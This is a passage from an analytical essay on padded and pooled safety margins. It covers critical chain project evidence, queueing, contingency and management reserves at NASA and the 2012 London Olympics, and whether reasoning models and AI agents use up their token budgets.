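Selecting successful cases is a more general problem. Realization Technologies' *Getting Durable Results with Critical Chain* draws on more than 200 company-wide implementations, but its stated purpose is to describe what successful adopters did. If 200 firms adopted a method that had no effect, and each firm's output rose or fell by chance from one year to the next with a standard deviation of 15%, the 20 luckiest firms would see output rise by 26% on average. A brochure about those 20 would show gains similar to those in the table, where output at Halle rose by 29%.

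Firms also tend to change their methods when things are going badly. Another customer on the list, the software company Amdocs, had eight projects in crisis in 2007 and none in 2008. Some of that improvement would probably have come anyway, because an unusually bad year is usually followed by a better one.

### Twelve aircraft down to seven

The best-known case is the Warner Robins Air Logistics Center in Georgia, which repairs C-5 transport aircraft for the US Air Force. According to Huang, the centre introduced critical chain over eight months from 2005 and cut the number of aircraft under repair from 12 to 7 without adding staff or equipment. Replacing the five aircraft returned to service would cost $2.4 billion, but the Air Force saved that money only if it would otherwise have bought five more.

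Grant and Gergely report that the centre's planners applied Goldratt's halving rule to the total repair time, placed feeding buffers on 120 side branches, trained the staff and installed new software.

According to Little's law, the average number of aircraft in a repair shop that runs steadily equals the number that leave each month multiplied by the number of months each one stays. If one aircraft leaves every month, 12 aircraft in the shop means a stay of 12 months, and 7 means a stay of 7 months. The fall from 12 aircraft to 7 and the 42% shorter stay are therefore the same improvement.

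A manager could in principle get this result without any buffer, by admitting fewer aircraft at a time and putting more mechanics on each. The stay would shorten as long as the shop still finished one aircraft a month. The pooled buffers may have helped keep output up while the shop held fewer aircraft, but the before-and-after figures can't show whether they did.

Grant and Gergely looked for better evidence in 38 peer-reviewed articles published between 1997 and 2009. Only two examined a real implementation in reasonable detail. One was the Warner Robins case, and the other concerned a power plant at an Italian oil refinery, where planners compared a maintenance shutdown with a similar one the year before. They reported shorter tasks, more reliable completion dates and fewer schedule changes. But the comparison covers only two shutdowns, and practice from the first could explain some of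 the improvement in the second.

Both cases also come from maintenance work in large facilities, which is more like factory work than product design. Grant and Gergely concluded that "the case is certainly not closed" and asked for studies that count the costs of software and training as well as the benefits.

### Fewer open projects

Goldratt's later guide for companies adopting critical chain illustrates the problem of simultaneous changes. As Stratton describes it, managers first cut the number of live projects by 25% immediately. They then use the people this frees to make sure that each of the other projects has what it needs before it starts. They start planning with buffers only after that. By Little's law, the first step alone shortens the average project by 25% if the company still completes as many projects a year.

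Huang tried to measure some of these steps separately, in games with 30 teams of seven people from 25 companies. Each team ran three similar 20-task projects that shared ten engineers, and promised a completion date for each project. In the first game, the teams managed the work as they saw fit. In the second, each engineer held only one task at a time, assigned by a fixed order of priority. A computer played the third game, with staggered projects and engineers who never started late or stretched their work. The promised dates were the same in all three games.

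| | Teams' own methods | One task at a time, fixed priorities | Staggered projects, no wasted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects on time | 31% | 67% | 100% |
| Average finish, first project | Day 176 | Day 140 | Day 108 |
| Average finish, third project | Day 261 | Day 245 | Day 197 |

More than half of the improvement in punctuality came in the second game, in which nobody pooled any margin. In the first game, switching between tasks added an average of 64 days to the time that a team's tasks were open, and teams worked on the wrong task an average of 13 times. Both figures fell almost to zero in the second game.

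The games exaggerate these effects somewhat. Their rules forced an engineer with several tasks to switch every three days, and the computer drew task durations assuming that about three quarters of engineers waste their spare time. The third game left out this assumption, and that change alone accounts for much of the last improvement. The teams also had practice by the second game, and no group played the first game twice for comparison.

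Real companies may lose less by letting people work on several things. Grant and Gergely report that Raz and his co-authors object, citing research suggesting that firms may do better when people work on two or three projects at once. An engineer waiting for a test result on one project can work on another.

### Simulations without bad habits

Herroelen and Leus simulated 17,600 projects, using 110 standard test problems with 7 to 50 tasks. They varied five choices a critical chain planner must make, including the buffer rule and how often to reschedule. An exact search for the best order of tasks made projects 4.45% shorter than a simple priority rule did, which is small compared with a project buffer but not negligible. Holding back the first tasks until their planned start dates, as the critical chain method requires, reduced unfinished work by only 2.69%, compared with 8.76% for the exact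 search.

However, all of these simulated projects used pooled buffers, so the experiment can help a planner choose among versions of critical chain but not decide whether to pool.

Huang's thesis addresses that question more directly. She simulated 1,000 runs of each plan to compare critical chain with PERT, which adds up average durations and then adds one allowance for the whole path. The simulation assumed that nobody started late, stretched a task or switched between tasks. The table gives her results for medium uncertainty, where a task most likely takes 10 days but may take from 3 to 28.

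| | PERT, tasks start as early as possible | Critical chain |
|---|---|---|
| Single project: promised finish | Day 97 | Day 100 |
| Single project: average finish | Day 87 | Day 87 |
| Single project: finished on time | 84% | 89% |
| Third of three projects: promised finish | Day 181 | Day 214 |
| Third of three projects: average finish | Day 171 | Day 206 |
| Third of three projects: finished on time | 80% | 80% |

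Huang found that critical chain and PERT took equally long for a single project. This result carries more weight than it would from a critic, because she set out to remove obstacles to adopting critical chain. She does credit critical chain with more reliable plans, and the difference looks impressive at high uncertainty, where 97% of critical chain projects finished on time, compared with 80% for PERT.

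But the critical chain plan had set a later date, day 137 instead of day 114. Under either method, the project had about a 90% chance of finishing by day 123 or 124, so a PERT planner who had promised day 137 would have met that date about as often as the critical chain planner. PERT's date was too early largely because of merging bias. At medium uncertainty, the seven tasks on the longest path average 83 days in total, but the project took 87 because other paths sometimes finished last. The critical chain buffer was large enough to cover this error, although the rule for sizing it doesn't calculate the error.

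PERT also pools margin in one respect, since its single allowance covers the whole path. Huang also tested a plan with local margins, in which every task kept its 90% estimate. For the single project, this plan gave a completion date of day 133, and nearly every simulated project met it. Here, as the arithmetic predicts, pooling allowed a completion date about five weeks earlier, but with less certainty of meeting it.

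In the simulation with three projects, the last project finished 35 days later under critical chain than under PERT, because critical chain deliberately delayed the start of the later projects. The simulation assumed that engineers lose no time switching between projects, so the delay had no benefit. If they do lose time, holding projects back may well be worthwhile.

When a simulation compares critical chain with conventional planning, the rules set for the conventional plan can determine the result. Goldratt published a simulation in which a critical chain project had an even chance of finishing by day 95 and a conventional one by day 111. Huang points out that his rules stopped the first task on each path from starting before its planned date. This hurts a conventional plan that schedules side branches as late as possible without feeding buffers. When she imposed the same restriction on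 PERT, the average completion time for a single project rose from 87 days to 94.

Other simulations disagree as well. Grant and Gergely summarise one that found a significant time saving from critical chain "when properly implemented", and another, modelled on the aircraft industry, in which some simpler ways of controlling several projects matched or beat buffer management. Montazeri rescheduled a seven-month construction project in critical chain software and concluded that the method could shorten it, but nobody carried out the new schedule to test this.

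### Replaying old demand

Pooling stock is easier to test than pooling project time, because a firm can simulate it with records of past orders before closing any warehouses. Those orders don't depend much on where the firm kept its goods, whereas how long a team's past work took may depend a good deal on how much time the team had.

In the earlier example, weekly demand at each of the nine warehouses has a standard deviation of 20 units. The planner adds up the nine demand figures for each past week and calculates the standard deviation of the totals, so she doesn't have to estimate the correlation between any two warehouses. If the result is 60, demand was independent, the square-root law holds for safety stock, and a central store needs 99 units. If it is 104, the average correlation was 0.25 and the store needs 171 units.

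Oeser and Romano found that many companies don't meet all of the square root law's conditions, so this calculation is safer than applying the law. The law overstates the saving when demand is correlated, and can understate it when goods move in full lorries.

A replay is only as reliable as its data, and in Du's example the first six weeks of data would have misled anyone who pooled the two markets. Comparing a firm's stock before and after it merges its warehouses can also mislead, because the firm may clear out old goods, drop slow-selling products or change its service target at the same time.

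### When nobody owns the queue

People who treat patients or answer calls can pool their spare capacity by sharing a queue. Suppose two doctors each take an average of 30 minutes per patient, so each can treat 2 patients an hour. Each gets an average of 1.6 new patients an hour and is therefore busy 80% of the time. Patients arrive at random, and treatment times follow an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few are very long. With separate queues, the average patient spends 1 / (2 − 1.6) = 2.5 hours in the department.

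If the doctors share one queue, neither is ever idle while a patient waits for the other. For two doctors who take *s* hours per patient and are busy a fraction *u* of the time, the average stay is

*s* / (1 − *u*²).

With *s* = 0.5 and *u* = 0.8, this gives 1.39 hours, or 83 minutes. Pooling cuts the stay by 44% without either doctor working faster.

The formula also assumes that pooling doesn't slow the doctors down. A doctor with her own queue knows that the people in it are waiting for her, and she gets a break if she clears it. In a shared queue, a doctor who works faster is given more patients than a slower colleague. Doctors also have less reason to chase a test result or free a bed, since the benefit goes partly to their colleagues' patients.

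A 10% slowdown cancels nearly all of the gain from pooling. If treatment takes 33 minutes instead of 30, the doctors are busy 88% of the time and the average stay in the shared queue is 146 minutes, almost as long as with separate queues. The loss is this large because delays grow steeply when people are nearly always busy.

A project buffer can weaken ownership in a similar way. Stratton reports Raz and his colleagues' concern that a team will feel less committed to an estimate once part of its time has moved into a common buffer. The promised date is less vulnerable to slower work than the queue. If all five teams in the running example worked 10% more slowly, the pooled plan would grow from 58.6 days to 64.5, so the client would still be promised an earlier date than under the padded plan of 69.2 days. But the average finish would slip from day 50 to day 55.

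### Separating the buffer from everything else

Pooling lets a planner promise an earlier date at the same level of confidence, as long as delays don't all coincide, and limiting the number of open projects shortens each one if total output holds up. Neither claim needs a field study to support it. The experiments on spare time make it plausible that a pooled buffer also gets people to finish sooner. The Warner Robins and refinery cases can't confirm this, because much more than the buffer changed in both.

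A company with many departments could find out by varying the two changes independently. It would draw lots to decide which departments limit their open projects and, separately, which pool their margins. With invented figures for the average duration of a project, the results might look like this:

| | Local margins | Pooled reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Usual number of open projects | 100 days | 95 days |
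| Limited number of open projects | 75 days | 74 days |

Here, limiting the number of projects saves 23 days on average, and pooling safety margins saves 3. A company that made both changes at once would see only the combined drop from 100 days to 74, and would probably credit critical chain with all of it.

The trial would have to be large. If the standard deviation of project durations is 30% of the mean, the company needs about 140 projects in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference in average duration. For a 3% difference, it needs nearly 1,600 per group. Projects in the same department share people and managers, so the trial would need even more. The company should also compare actual durations and hours worked, since a department can finish on time more often just by promising later dates.

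Few companies could run such a trial, but any large adopter could run a version of it at little extra cost. Under Goldratt's guide, managers already cut the number of live projects first and introduce buffers later. If they waited six months between the two steps and randomly chose which departments introduced buffers first, they could measure most of the difference.

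## Who may release a central reserve: contingency and management reserves

A company that pools its margins must decide who may release the money. If a team can draw on the reserve whenever it likes, the reserve soon works like a local margin. A committee far from the work may approve almost everything, or answer too late to help. Large projects usually split the money between a contingency reserve, which the project manager controls, and a management reserve, which someone more senior controls.

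### Two reserves under confusing names

The Project Management Institute distinguishes a contingency reserve from a management reserve. A contingency reserve covers risks that planners have identified, such as a test that may fail, and the project manager usually controls it. A management reserve covers work that nobody foresaw but that still falls within the project's scope, and the project manager has to ask her superiors to release it. Neither reserve should pay for extras that the client requests.

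The reserves also differ in whether they count in the baseline, the planned spending against which managers measure performance. The institute includes the contingency reserve and leaves out the management reserve. Suppose the five teams from the earlier example plan to spend $50,000, have a contingency reserve of $6,000, and end up spending $54,000. They are $2,000 under the baseline of $56,000, but they would be $4,000 over if the baseline left out the contingency reserve. A manager can therefore use a reserve inside the baseline without anyone noticing an overrun. If the reserve is outside the baseline, every withdrawal is visible, but a manager who fears a bad report may pad her ordinary budget instead.

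American government contracts use the same two names differently. GAO's *Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide* gives the management reserve to the contractor and the contingency to the government. These contracts often require earned-value management, which compares the planned cost of completed work with its actual cost. The usual standard is EIA-748, and AACE International (2020), an association of cost engineers, publishes a recommended practice for handling reserves under it.

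| | Contingency | Management reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Project Management Institute | Project manager holds it for identified risks; inside the baseline | Senior managers hold it for unforeseen work; outside the baseline |
| US earned-value rules | Government customer holds it, outside the contract's budget | Contractor's project manager holds it for unplanned work within scope; outside the baseline |
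| GAO's cost guide | Government holds it for events the contractor can't control | Contractor holds it for risks within the contract's scope |

A project manager at an American contractor thus controls the management reserve, while one who follows the institute's definitions needs permission to use it. According to EFCOG, a group of US Department of Energy contractors, the Federal Acquisition Regulation doesn't define management reserve, and it defines contingency differently from the department. Because the terms vary, anyone comparing two projects' reserves needs to know who can release the money in each.

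### Money allocated is money spent

The main argument for holding reserve money centrally is that teams rarely return what they don't need. Kujawski, Alvaro and Edwards, in *Incorporating Psychological Influences in Probabilistic Cost Analysis* (2004), build this into a cost model under the name "Money Allocated Is Money Spent", a phrase they take from an earlier study by Gordon. In their model, a part of a project with a budget *b* that turns out to need *X* costs whichever is larger, so the project's total includes every overrun with no savings to offset them.

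If each of the five teams had a budget of $10,000, together they would spend $56,000 on average instead of $50,000, just as fixed start dates lengthened their project from 50 days to 56.

Kujawski and colleagues apply the model to an invented engineering project with nine parts, including software, firmware and testing. An expert gives low, middle and high cost estimates for each part. For example, the expert estimates that the firmware has a 10% chance of costing less than $634,000 and a 10% chance of costing more than $961,000. Because experts tend to be overconfident, the model widens these ranges by treating each 10% chance as a 20% chance. It also uses a correlation of 0.6 between the costs of parts in the same subsystem and 0.4 between other parts.

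The table shows results from 10,000 simulated projects under each budget rule. The reserve is the extra money the project manager needs for an 80% chance of staying within the total.

| Budget for each part | Sum of the nine budgets | Central reserve | Total for an 80% chance | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None fixed, all savings shared | – | – | $8.63m | $7.66m |
| Median | $7.00m | $1.77m | $8.77m | $8.06m |
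| Mean | $7.67m | $1.32m | $8.99m | $8.44m |
| 75th percentile | $8.47m | $0.86m | $9.33m | – |

Setting budgets at the median makes a project's expected cost 5% higher than if it shared all its savings, and setting them at the mean makes it 10% higher. A manager who cuts the budgets from the 75th percentile to the median takes about $1.5 million from the nine parts and has to add only $0.9 million to the reserve.

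A planner who ignores this effect would expect $8.63 million to give an 80% chance of success. The true chance is 73% if she sets budgets at the mean and 52% if she sets them at the 75th percentile.

The argument holds even if engineers don't pad their estimates. Kujawski and colleagues say Goldratt's account of engineers inflating estimates doesn't match their experience of research and complex engineering, where people are more often too optimistic. An optimistic team can still spend the money left over when a task goes well.

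However, the model's main behavioural claim, that teams spend every leftover dollar, is assumed and not tested. In the Sydney experiment, people used only about half of the spare time in their estimates. If teams spent half their leftover money, the two increases would shrink to 2.6% and 5.1%.

The model also assumes that the central holder spends nothing unless a part overruns. If she too spends whatever she has, the project with median budgets costs at least $8.77 million, and the reserve raises its expected cost. Smaller budgets also bring her more requests. On average, four or five of the nine parts overrun with budgets at the median, compared with about two at the 75th percentile.

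### NASA's two budgets

NASA normally budgets a project at a 70% joint confidence level, meaning a 70% probability that the project will both stay within its budget and finish on time. It requires a written justification for anything lower. The project manager has to receive enough money for a level of at least 50%, and headquarters can hold the difference.

On cost alone, this rule would give the five teams $50,000 and headquarters about $3,500. The teams would need some of the headquarters money half the time, and in three cases out of ten it wouldn't be enough. If the teams shared their savings, they would draw $1,400 from headquarters on average and leave $2,100 unspent.

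GAO's *NASA Assessments of Major Projects* (2026) describes the two commitments behind this arrangement. The management agreement, in effect a contract between NASA and the project manager, includes the reserves that the manager controls. The agency baseline commitment adds any reserves that headquarters holds. NASA measures its performance against this larger total, so a project can use up the headquarters reserve without reporting an overrun. NASA gives GAO the management agreement figures but doesn't have to publish them, so outsiders can see when a project exceeds its baseline commitment but usually not when it exceeds its management agreement.

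Congress also requires NASA to notify it when a project's development cost is likely to exceed the baseline by 15% or more. If the overrun is above 30%, work can continue beyond a set period only if Congress reauthorises the project.

GAO's report makes it possible to follow some of the money:

| Project | What happened | Where the money went |
|---|---|---|
| Dragonfly, a lander for Saturn's moon Titan | The project faced possible funding shortfalls | Headquarters agreed in April 2026 to provide about $216 million |
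| NEO Surveyor, an asteroid telescope | The project had too little reserve for 2025 | It moved $35 million forward from 2026 |
| IMAP, a space probe | It launched three months early with $22.2 million of reserves unused | The project kept the money for its operations phase |

The money for Dragonfly equals about 6% of the project's $3.4 billion lifetime cost, and the project remains within its baseline. Its difficulties were partly due to NASA's own funding schedule, because limits on earlier funding had pushed work from 2025 into 2026. The project needed a separate top-up to pay for that work.

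IMAP left money unused, as a central planner would hope, but the money didn't go back to headquarters. A little over half covered known increases in the project's operating costs, and the rest went into its operations reserve. NASA may well have had to provide some of this money anyway, but whatever IMAP keeps can't be spent on another project such as Dragonfly.

Most of NASA's 18 major projects in development reported no new overrun in the past year, but the exceptions were expensive. The Orion crew capsule has exceeded its original development baseline of $6.8 billion by about $3.5 billion, nearly three quarters of the combined overruns of all 18 projects. A headquarters reserve evidently does little to restrain spending on a project that the agency can't do without.

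NASA halted a new launch tower in February 2026, when the contractor's estimate exceeded the risk allowance in the project's $1.9 billion baseline by more than $100 million. But NASA had just redesigned the missions that were to use the tower, so the decision is weak evidence that NASA would stop a project for overspending alone.

### The London Olympics

In March 2007 the British government set a public budget of £9.3 billion for the 2012 Olympics, including a contingency of £2.7 billion. It released £500 million of the contingency to the Olympic Delivery Authority, which built the venues, and kept the rest for ministers to release on request. When private investment in the athletes' village became unavailable in the financial crisis, some of the contingency replaced it. The final public cost was about £8.8 billion, roughly £500 million under budget.

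The money-allocated model would predict a worse outcome than this if the builders had controlled the budget themselves. Ministers could not simply refuse a request to finish the stadium, because the opening date was fixed, yet they still had money left at the end. The size of the reserve must have helped. The 2007 budget was more than twice the estimate in London's original bid, so the money left over doesn't prove that the Games were cheap or that ministers were strict.

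### When to say yes

If the holder of a reserve judges each request on its merits, she will hear a good reason nearly every time, and approval will become routine. This is less likely if she writes down in advance what justifies a release. For example, a team might qualify if a part has failed its acceptance test and the repair costs more than the team has left. The team would have to show the test report and a supplier's quote.

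She can also count requests, much as a manager can count overruns to detect padding. If each team's budget equals its expected cost, and costs are independent and normally distributed, bad luck alone would leave fifteen or more teams in twenty needing help only about 2% of the time. When that many ask, either the budgets are too low or the teams have learned that requests get approved.

US earned-value rules usefully bar a contractor from using the management reserve to erase an overrun that has already occurred. A team therefore has to ask before it spends the money, when the holder of the reserve can still refuse. Once a centre has paid for half a project, it finds it hard to abandon the rest.

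### Getting money back

The five teams' reserve of $8,600 is large enough only if teams that underspend hand back the money they don't spend. If nobody does, the holder needs about $11,300 for the same 90% chance of staying within the total.

She should therefore release money for a stated purpose and take back whatever that purpose doesn't require. If a team receives $3,000 for a repair that costs $1,800, the other $1,200 returns to the reserve. Because the team would lose the $1,200, it has a reason to find another use for it, as it would with an unspent budget at the end of a financial year. Letting the team keep a quarter of the unspent money makes this less tempting, though the team might then exaggerate the cost of repairs so that more is left over.

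The reserve should also shrink as the work proceeds. Kujawski and colleagues recommend recalculating it regularly, since uncertainty normally falls as a project matures. Once two of the five teams have finished on budget, $6,700 is enough for the other three, and the holder can release $1,900. When only one team is left, she needs $3,800. If she keeps the full $8,600 until the end, somebody will probably spend it.

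### Raids and delays

A client who wants an extra feature, a manager whose project is in trouble, or a finance ministry looking for savings may try to take an untouched reserve. The reserve is easy to cut because it doesn't yet pay for anyone's work. The White House proposed cutting NASA's budget by 24% for 2026 and 23% for 2027. Congress largely rejected the first cut, but such proposals still give an agency reason to commit its reserves early.

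Publishing the reserve's balance and the reason for each withdrawal makes misuse harder to hide, but it also lets contractors see how much money is available while they negotiate their prices. The reserve's holder can avoid this by showing the figures to an auditor immediately and publishing them after signing the contracts.

A reserve can also be large enough and still arrive too late. NEO Surveyor ran short because of how NASA had spread its reserves across the years, and the project team was still worried about 2026 and 2027 after moving the $35 million. If a stopped team costs $400 a day and it takes ten working days to decide whether to release $1,000 for a part, the wait costs $4,000, and the team will keep a hidden margin next time.

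The remedy is to let the project manager approve small requests. If each of the five teams asks for exactly its overrun, about half the requests are for less than $2,000, but these account for only a fifth of the money. A limit of $2,000 therefore halves the number of requests that go to the senior holder, who still controls 80% of the spending. The senior holder has to watch for teams that split a $4,000 request into three to stay under the limit.

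### A holder with no project to finish

A project manager who controls the whole reserve has a strong incentive to spend it, because people judge her by whether the project succeeds. NASA's headquarters is less involved in each project, but it too answers for the agency's results. Since its reserve lies inside the baseline, headquarters can release all of it without making those results look worse, so it has an incentive to refuse only when a project would exceed the baseline.

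Someone who isn't responsible for delivery can refuse requests more easily, but may refuse too often. If a finance officer earns praise only for the money left in the reserve, she will reject a $1,000 request that would prevent a delay costing $3,000. She may also know too little about the work to tell whether a claimed emergency is real. A project can limit both problems by having an engineer from outside the project check the evidence and by setting a deadline of, say, three days for a decision. If the deadline passes, the request should go to a named superior, because automatic approval would reward the holder for doing nothing and automatic refusal would bring back the hidden margins.

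## Do reasoning models use up the token budget they are given?

In the experiments on spare time, people used roughly a third to a half of the extra minutes. If AI agents treat spare compute the same way, moving it into a central reserve would reduce how much they use as well as how much they hold. But fatigue, the chance to go home early and worry about next year's budget don't affect a language model, so it could easily behave differently.

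### What a reasoning model does with tokens

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. Users normally pay for the tokens in both, so a one-word answer can be expensive if 20,000 tokens of working come first.

Developers produce this behaviour mainly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program checks its answers, and training makes the patterns that led to correct answers more likely. Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* explains that DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, was rewarded for correct answers in the right format. A correct answer after 10,000 tokens gets the same reward as one after 1,000, so this kind of reward does little to encourage shorter reasoning.

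Users and developers can limit the working in four ways:

- A hard cap makes the software cut the model off after a set number of tokens, without telling it in advance.
- A stated target is a request in the prompt, such as "use fewer than 500 tokens".
- An effort setting, such as low, medium or high, tells the model how thoroughly to work.
- A running count shows the model, as it works, how many tokens it has left.

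A model can't stretch its work to fill a token cap it isn't shown. If a higher cap raises average use, that is probably because the software cuts fewer answers short. When the user states a target, a Parkinson effect would mean that a higher target leads to longer reasoning but no better answers. A model that uses more tokens at a high effort setting is following instructions, so the extra tokens are wasted only if they go to problems that don't need them. A model that is shown a running count of its tokens is most like a project team that can see its spare days.

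Anthropic used to let users set a maximum number of thinking tokens. Its August 2025 documentation, *extended thinking*, warned that Claude might not use the whole budget, especially when it was above 32,000 tokens. By June 2026, Anthropic recommended the effort setting wherever adaptive thinking was available. Docker's *Thinking / Reasoning* says that adaptive thinking lets the model decide how much to think.

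### Caps the model can't see

Small models often leave most of a large cap unused. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) tested small Qwen and DeepSeek models on auction bids with a cap of 4,096 tokens. The models reached the cap in at most 1.1% of decisions and typically stopped after 980 to 1,390 tokens.

A reasoning model with a tight token cap can use all its tokens without returning an answer. In *The Copy Ceiling* (2026), a model with a cap of 1,536 tokens often used them all on its working. In one set of runs, this left between 36% and 50% of the questions unanswered. With a cap of 4,096 tokens and one retry at 8,192, that share fell to between 1.8% and 5.4%. The higher cap presumably raised average token use, but it let the model answer more questions.

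*Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) describes behavior that sounds more like Parkinson's law. When Gemini 3.8 Flash, a 2026 model, played a guessing game at high effort, it spent 30,000 to 61,000 tokens of reasoning on a single call and ran out of room for its answer. According to the paper, raising the cap didn't help "because thinking scales to fill it." However, a model that needs 100,000 tokens will also fill a cap of 64,000 and then one of 80,000. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter would have to keep raising the cap until the model stopped by itself. The game hardly seems to require so much reasoning, since Gemini at medium effort beat two rival models at high effort.

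### Reasoning past the answer

Reasoning models waste tokens on easy problems. In *THOUGHTTERMINATOR*, Pu, Saxon and colleagues (2025) counted how many more tokens each model used on a question than the shortest correct answer from any of their models. The reasoning model QwQ-32B used 11,248 extra tokens on average, while seven of the eight ordinary models used fewer than 500. Pu and colleagues also wrote 500 very easy questions, and on the mathematical ones, models that used more tokens were no more accurate.

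This measure exaggerates the waste, because the shortest success among many attempts is partly luck. Similarly, a manager who judged every team by the fastest time ever recorded would overestimate their padding.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, looked for where the correct answer first appears in a model's reasoning. In one example, a model reached it after 500 tokens and then wrote another 452. More than half of the correct responses from the three models they examined contained further steps after the correct answer first appeared. Some of those steps were checks, which may be useful even when they find nothing wrong, because checking may catch errors in other responses.

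Huang and colleagues' training experiment gives better evidence. Ordinary sampling chooses one token at a time and can easily miss a good place to stop. Their method, SAGE, follows several lines of reasoning at once and keeps those to which the model assigns the highest average probability. On these lines, the marker that ends the reasoning tends to rank first among the possible next tokens as soon as it appears among them. The researchers then used SAGE to generate two of every eight practice answers in further training.

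After this training, Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, used 2,753 tokens instead of 5,640 on a standard set of mathematics problems, and its accuracy stayed at 94.4%. On harder competition problems, token use fell from 18,342 to 9,183 and accuracy fell from 67.3% to 66.0%. Further training without SAGE also reduced token use, but by less. About half of the original tokens were unnecessary, at least on the easier problems.

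But neither study shows that models waste more tokens when they have a larger budget. If a model always writes twice as much as a task requires, taking away the unused part of its budget won't make it write less.

### Asking for a certain length

Han, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* that stating a token limit can greatly shorten a model's reasoning if the limit is realistic. They asked GPT-4o-mini to add up the hours of someone's evening activities. Told only to think step by step, it used 258 tokens. A limit of 50 tokens reduced this to 86, but a limit of 10 produced 157. All three answers were correct. Han and colleagues suggest that a model stops following a limit that is too low and goes back to longer reasoning. When they had models first estimate a suitable budget for each question, token use fell by 67% on average and accuracy fell by less than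 3%.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) comes closer to testing for a Parkinson effect. Told in the prompt to use at most 256 tokens of reasoning on school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B used 433; told to use at most 1,024, it used 735. The paper concludes that the target doesn't reliably control the length. Even so, raising the target by 768 tokens increased use by 302, or 39 for every 100 added, without improving accuracy. That is about as large as the effect in the human experiments. The effect may well fade at higher targets, since the model left more than a quarter of the 1,024 tokens unused.

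Tests of token budgets have to record how many tokens the model actually used. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) requested ceilings between 0 and 8,192 thinking tokens for two open models through a commercial gateway. Both models averaged between 1,074 and 1,617 tokens at every setting, including zero. The models may not have followed the ceiling, or the gateway may not have passed it on.

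Developers can also train a model to keep to a set length. *SelfBudgeter* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reproduced an earlier method of this kind, L1, and tested it with different limits. On school mathematics, the reproduced model averaged 569 tokens with a limit of 512 and 634 tokens with a limit of 3,600. On harder problems it used about 1,540 tokens with either limit, which is three times the lower limit and less than half of the higher one. The model clearly didn't use up the larger budget, though a reproduction by a rival team is weak evidence about L1 itself.

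In Li and colleagues' own method, the model states a budget before it solves the problem. If training rewarded it only for matching that budget, it could give a high estimate and then work slowly, as some participants in Sydney did. The reward therefore penalises a budget larger than the length the model had already needed for a correct answer. For correct answers, the reward is also highest at the short end of the permitted range. On the harder problems, token use fell from 3,731 to 919 and accuracy from 76.3% to 74.2%.

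Effort settings rely on similar training. According to Raschka, the developers of Inkling, an open model from 2026, penalized the model for each token during training, and penalized it more when the prompt asked for low effort. The model therefore learned to write more at high effort. The developers intended this, but a user who leaves the setting on high for simple questions will still waste money.

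### Agents that leave their budget unspent

An agent works in steps and uses tools, such as a search engine, between them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, set different limits on agents' tool calls and counted how many they made. On hard research questions, an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.95 searches with a limit of 50 and 14.24 with a limit of 100. It answered only about one question in eight correctly, so it often stopped too early. The agent had no running count of its budget and stopped searching once it had a plausible answer or got stuck.

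Liu and colleagues then added a running count after every tool call. In a customer-service test with Gemini 2.5 Flash and a budget of ten calls, this reduced the agent's use from 6.29 calls to 5.38 and raised its success rate from 47.8% to 55.5%. With a budget of 50 calls, use rose slightly, from 6.59 to 6.82, which still left 86% of the budget unused.

Agents received the running count along with advice on how to spend the budget and an instruction to make the best use of it, so the experiment can't show how they respond to the count alone.

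Coding agents used far more of their extra budget. On 500 software repairs with Gemini 3 Flash Preview, raising the limit from 50 tool calls to 70 increased average use from 46.0 to 53.6 calls. But the share of repairs completed rose from 36.8% to 63.0%, so the 50-call limit had been too low.

Some software makes an agent use its budget even if it would have stopped sooner. The s1 project of 2025 used "budget forcing", which adds a word such as "Wait" when the model is about to finish. Liu and colleagues adapted this for agents by telling them to keep searching because they still had calls left. Accuracy rose at first and then levelled off. We can learn little from this result about how much of its budget an agent would use unprompted, just as a manager who sends an engineer back to her desk until day 14 learns nothing about how fast she works.

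Anthropic's *Task budgets*, documentation from June 2026, describes a commercial feature that shows several Claude models a running countdown of their token budget as they work. The countdown covers thinking, tool calls, tool results and the final text. The budget is advisory, so a firm limit requires a separate hard cap. If the budget is clearly too small, the model may refuse the task, reduce its scope or stop early. Anthropic recommends measuring token use without a budget, then starting with a budget at the 99th percentile of that use. This gives each task a very cautious local margin, which is harmless only if the model doesn't expand its work to fill it. The documentation gives no figures on whether models expand their work in this way.

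### Why models overspend

An engineer with spare days may deliberately slow down, polish her work or hide an early finish, whereas a model's excess tokens come mostly from its training. If the reward depends only on the answer, training does not penalize extra tokens. Han and colleagues suggest that human raters also encourage length by preferring detailed responses. Models that fail to stop at the right point, as in the SAGE study, waste tokens even when the user has set no budget.

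The remedies also differ. A manager can shorten an engineer's allowance and promise not to punish her for overrunning. A developer can penalize token use during training or improve the model's rule for stopping, which reduces waste under any budget. The two cases are most alike when developers reward a model for matching a stated length, because the model then has the same incentive as the participants in Sydney who earned money only for accurate estimates.

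Agents also spend too long on tasks they can't complete. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded agents working without a budget, then replayed each run and asked the model at every step how much more it would need. They tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on four kinds of task. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated how much more they would need more often than they overestimated it. When a run failed, they usually didn't recognise the failure until the last fifth of the run.

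These models are closer to the optimistic engineers in Kujawski's experience than to Goldratt's people who pad their estimates. But their optimism can look like a Parkinson effect. If one task in five is hopeless and the agent keeps trying until its budget runs out, raising the budget by 100,000 tokens adds an average of 20,000 tokens per task without solving any of the hopeless ones. Lin and colleagues found that stopping when the model declared a task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens on failed runs. It also lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of those tasks were possible.

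### When extra tokens are worth buying

When GPT-4o-mini answered without any working in Han and colleagues' example, it used only 15 tokens and got the sum wrong. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, with caps of 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. Tight caps also reduced accuracy substantially there, though models with concise working lost less.

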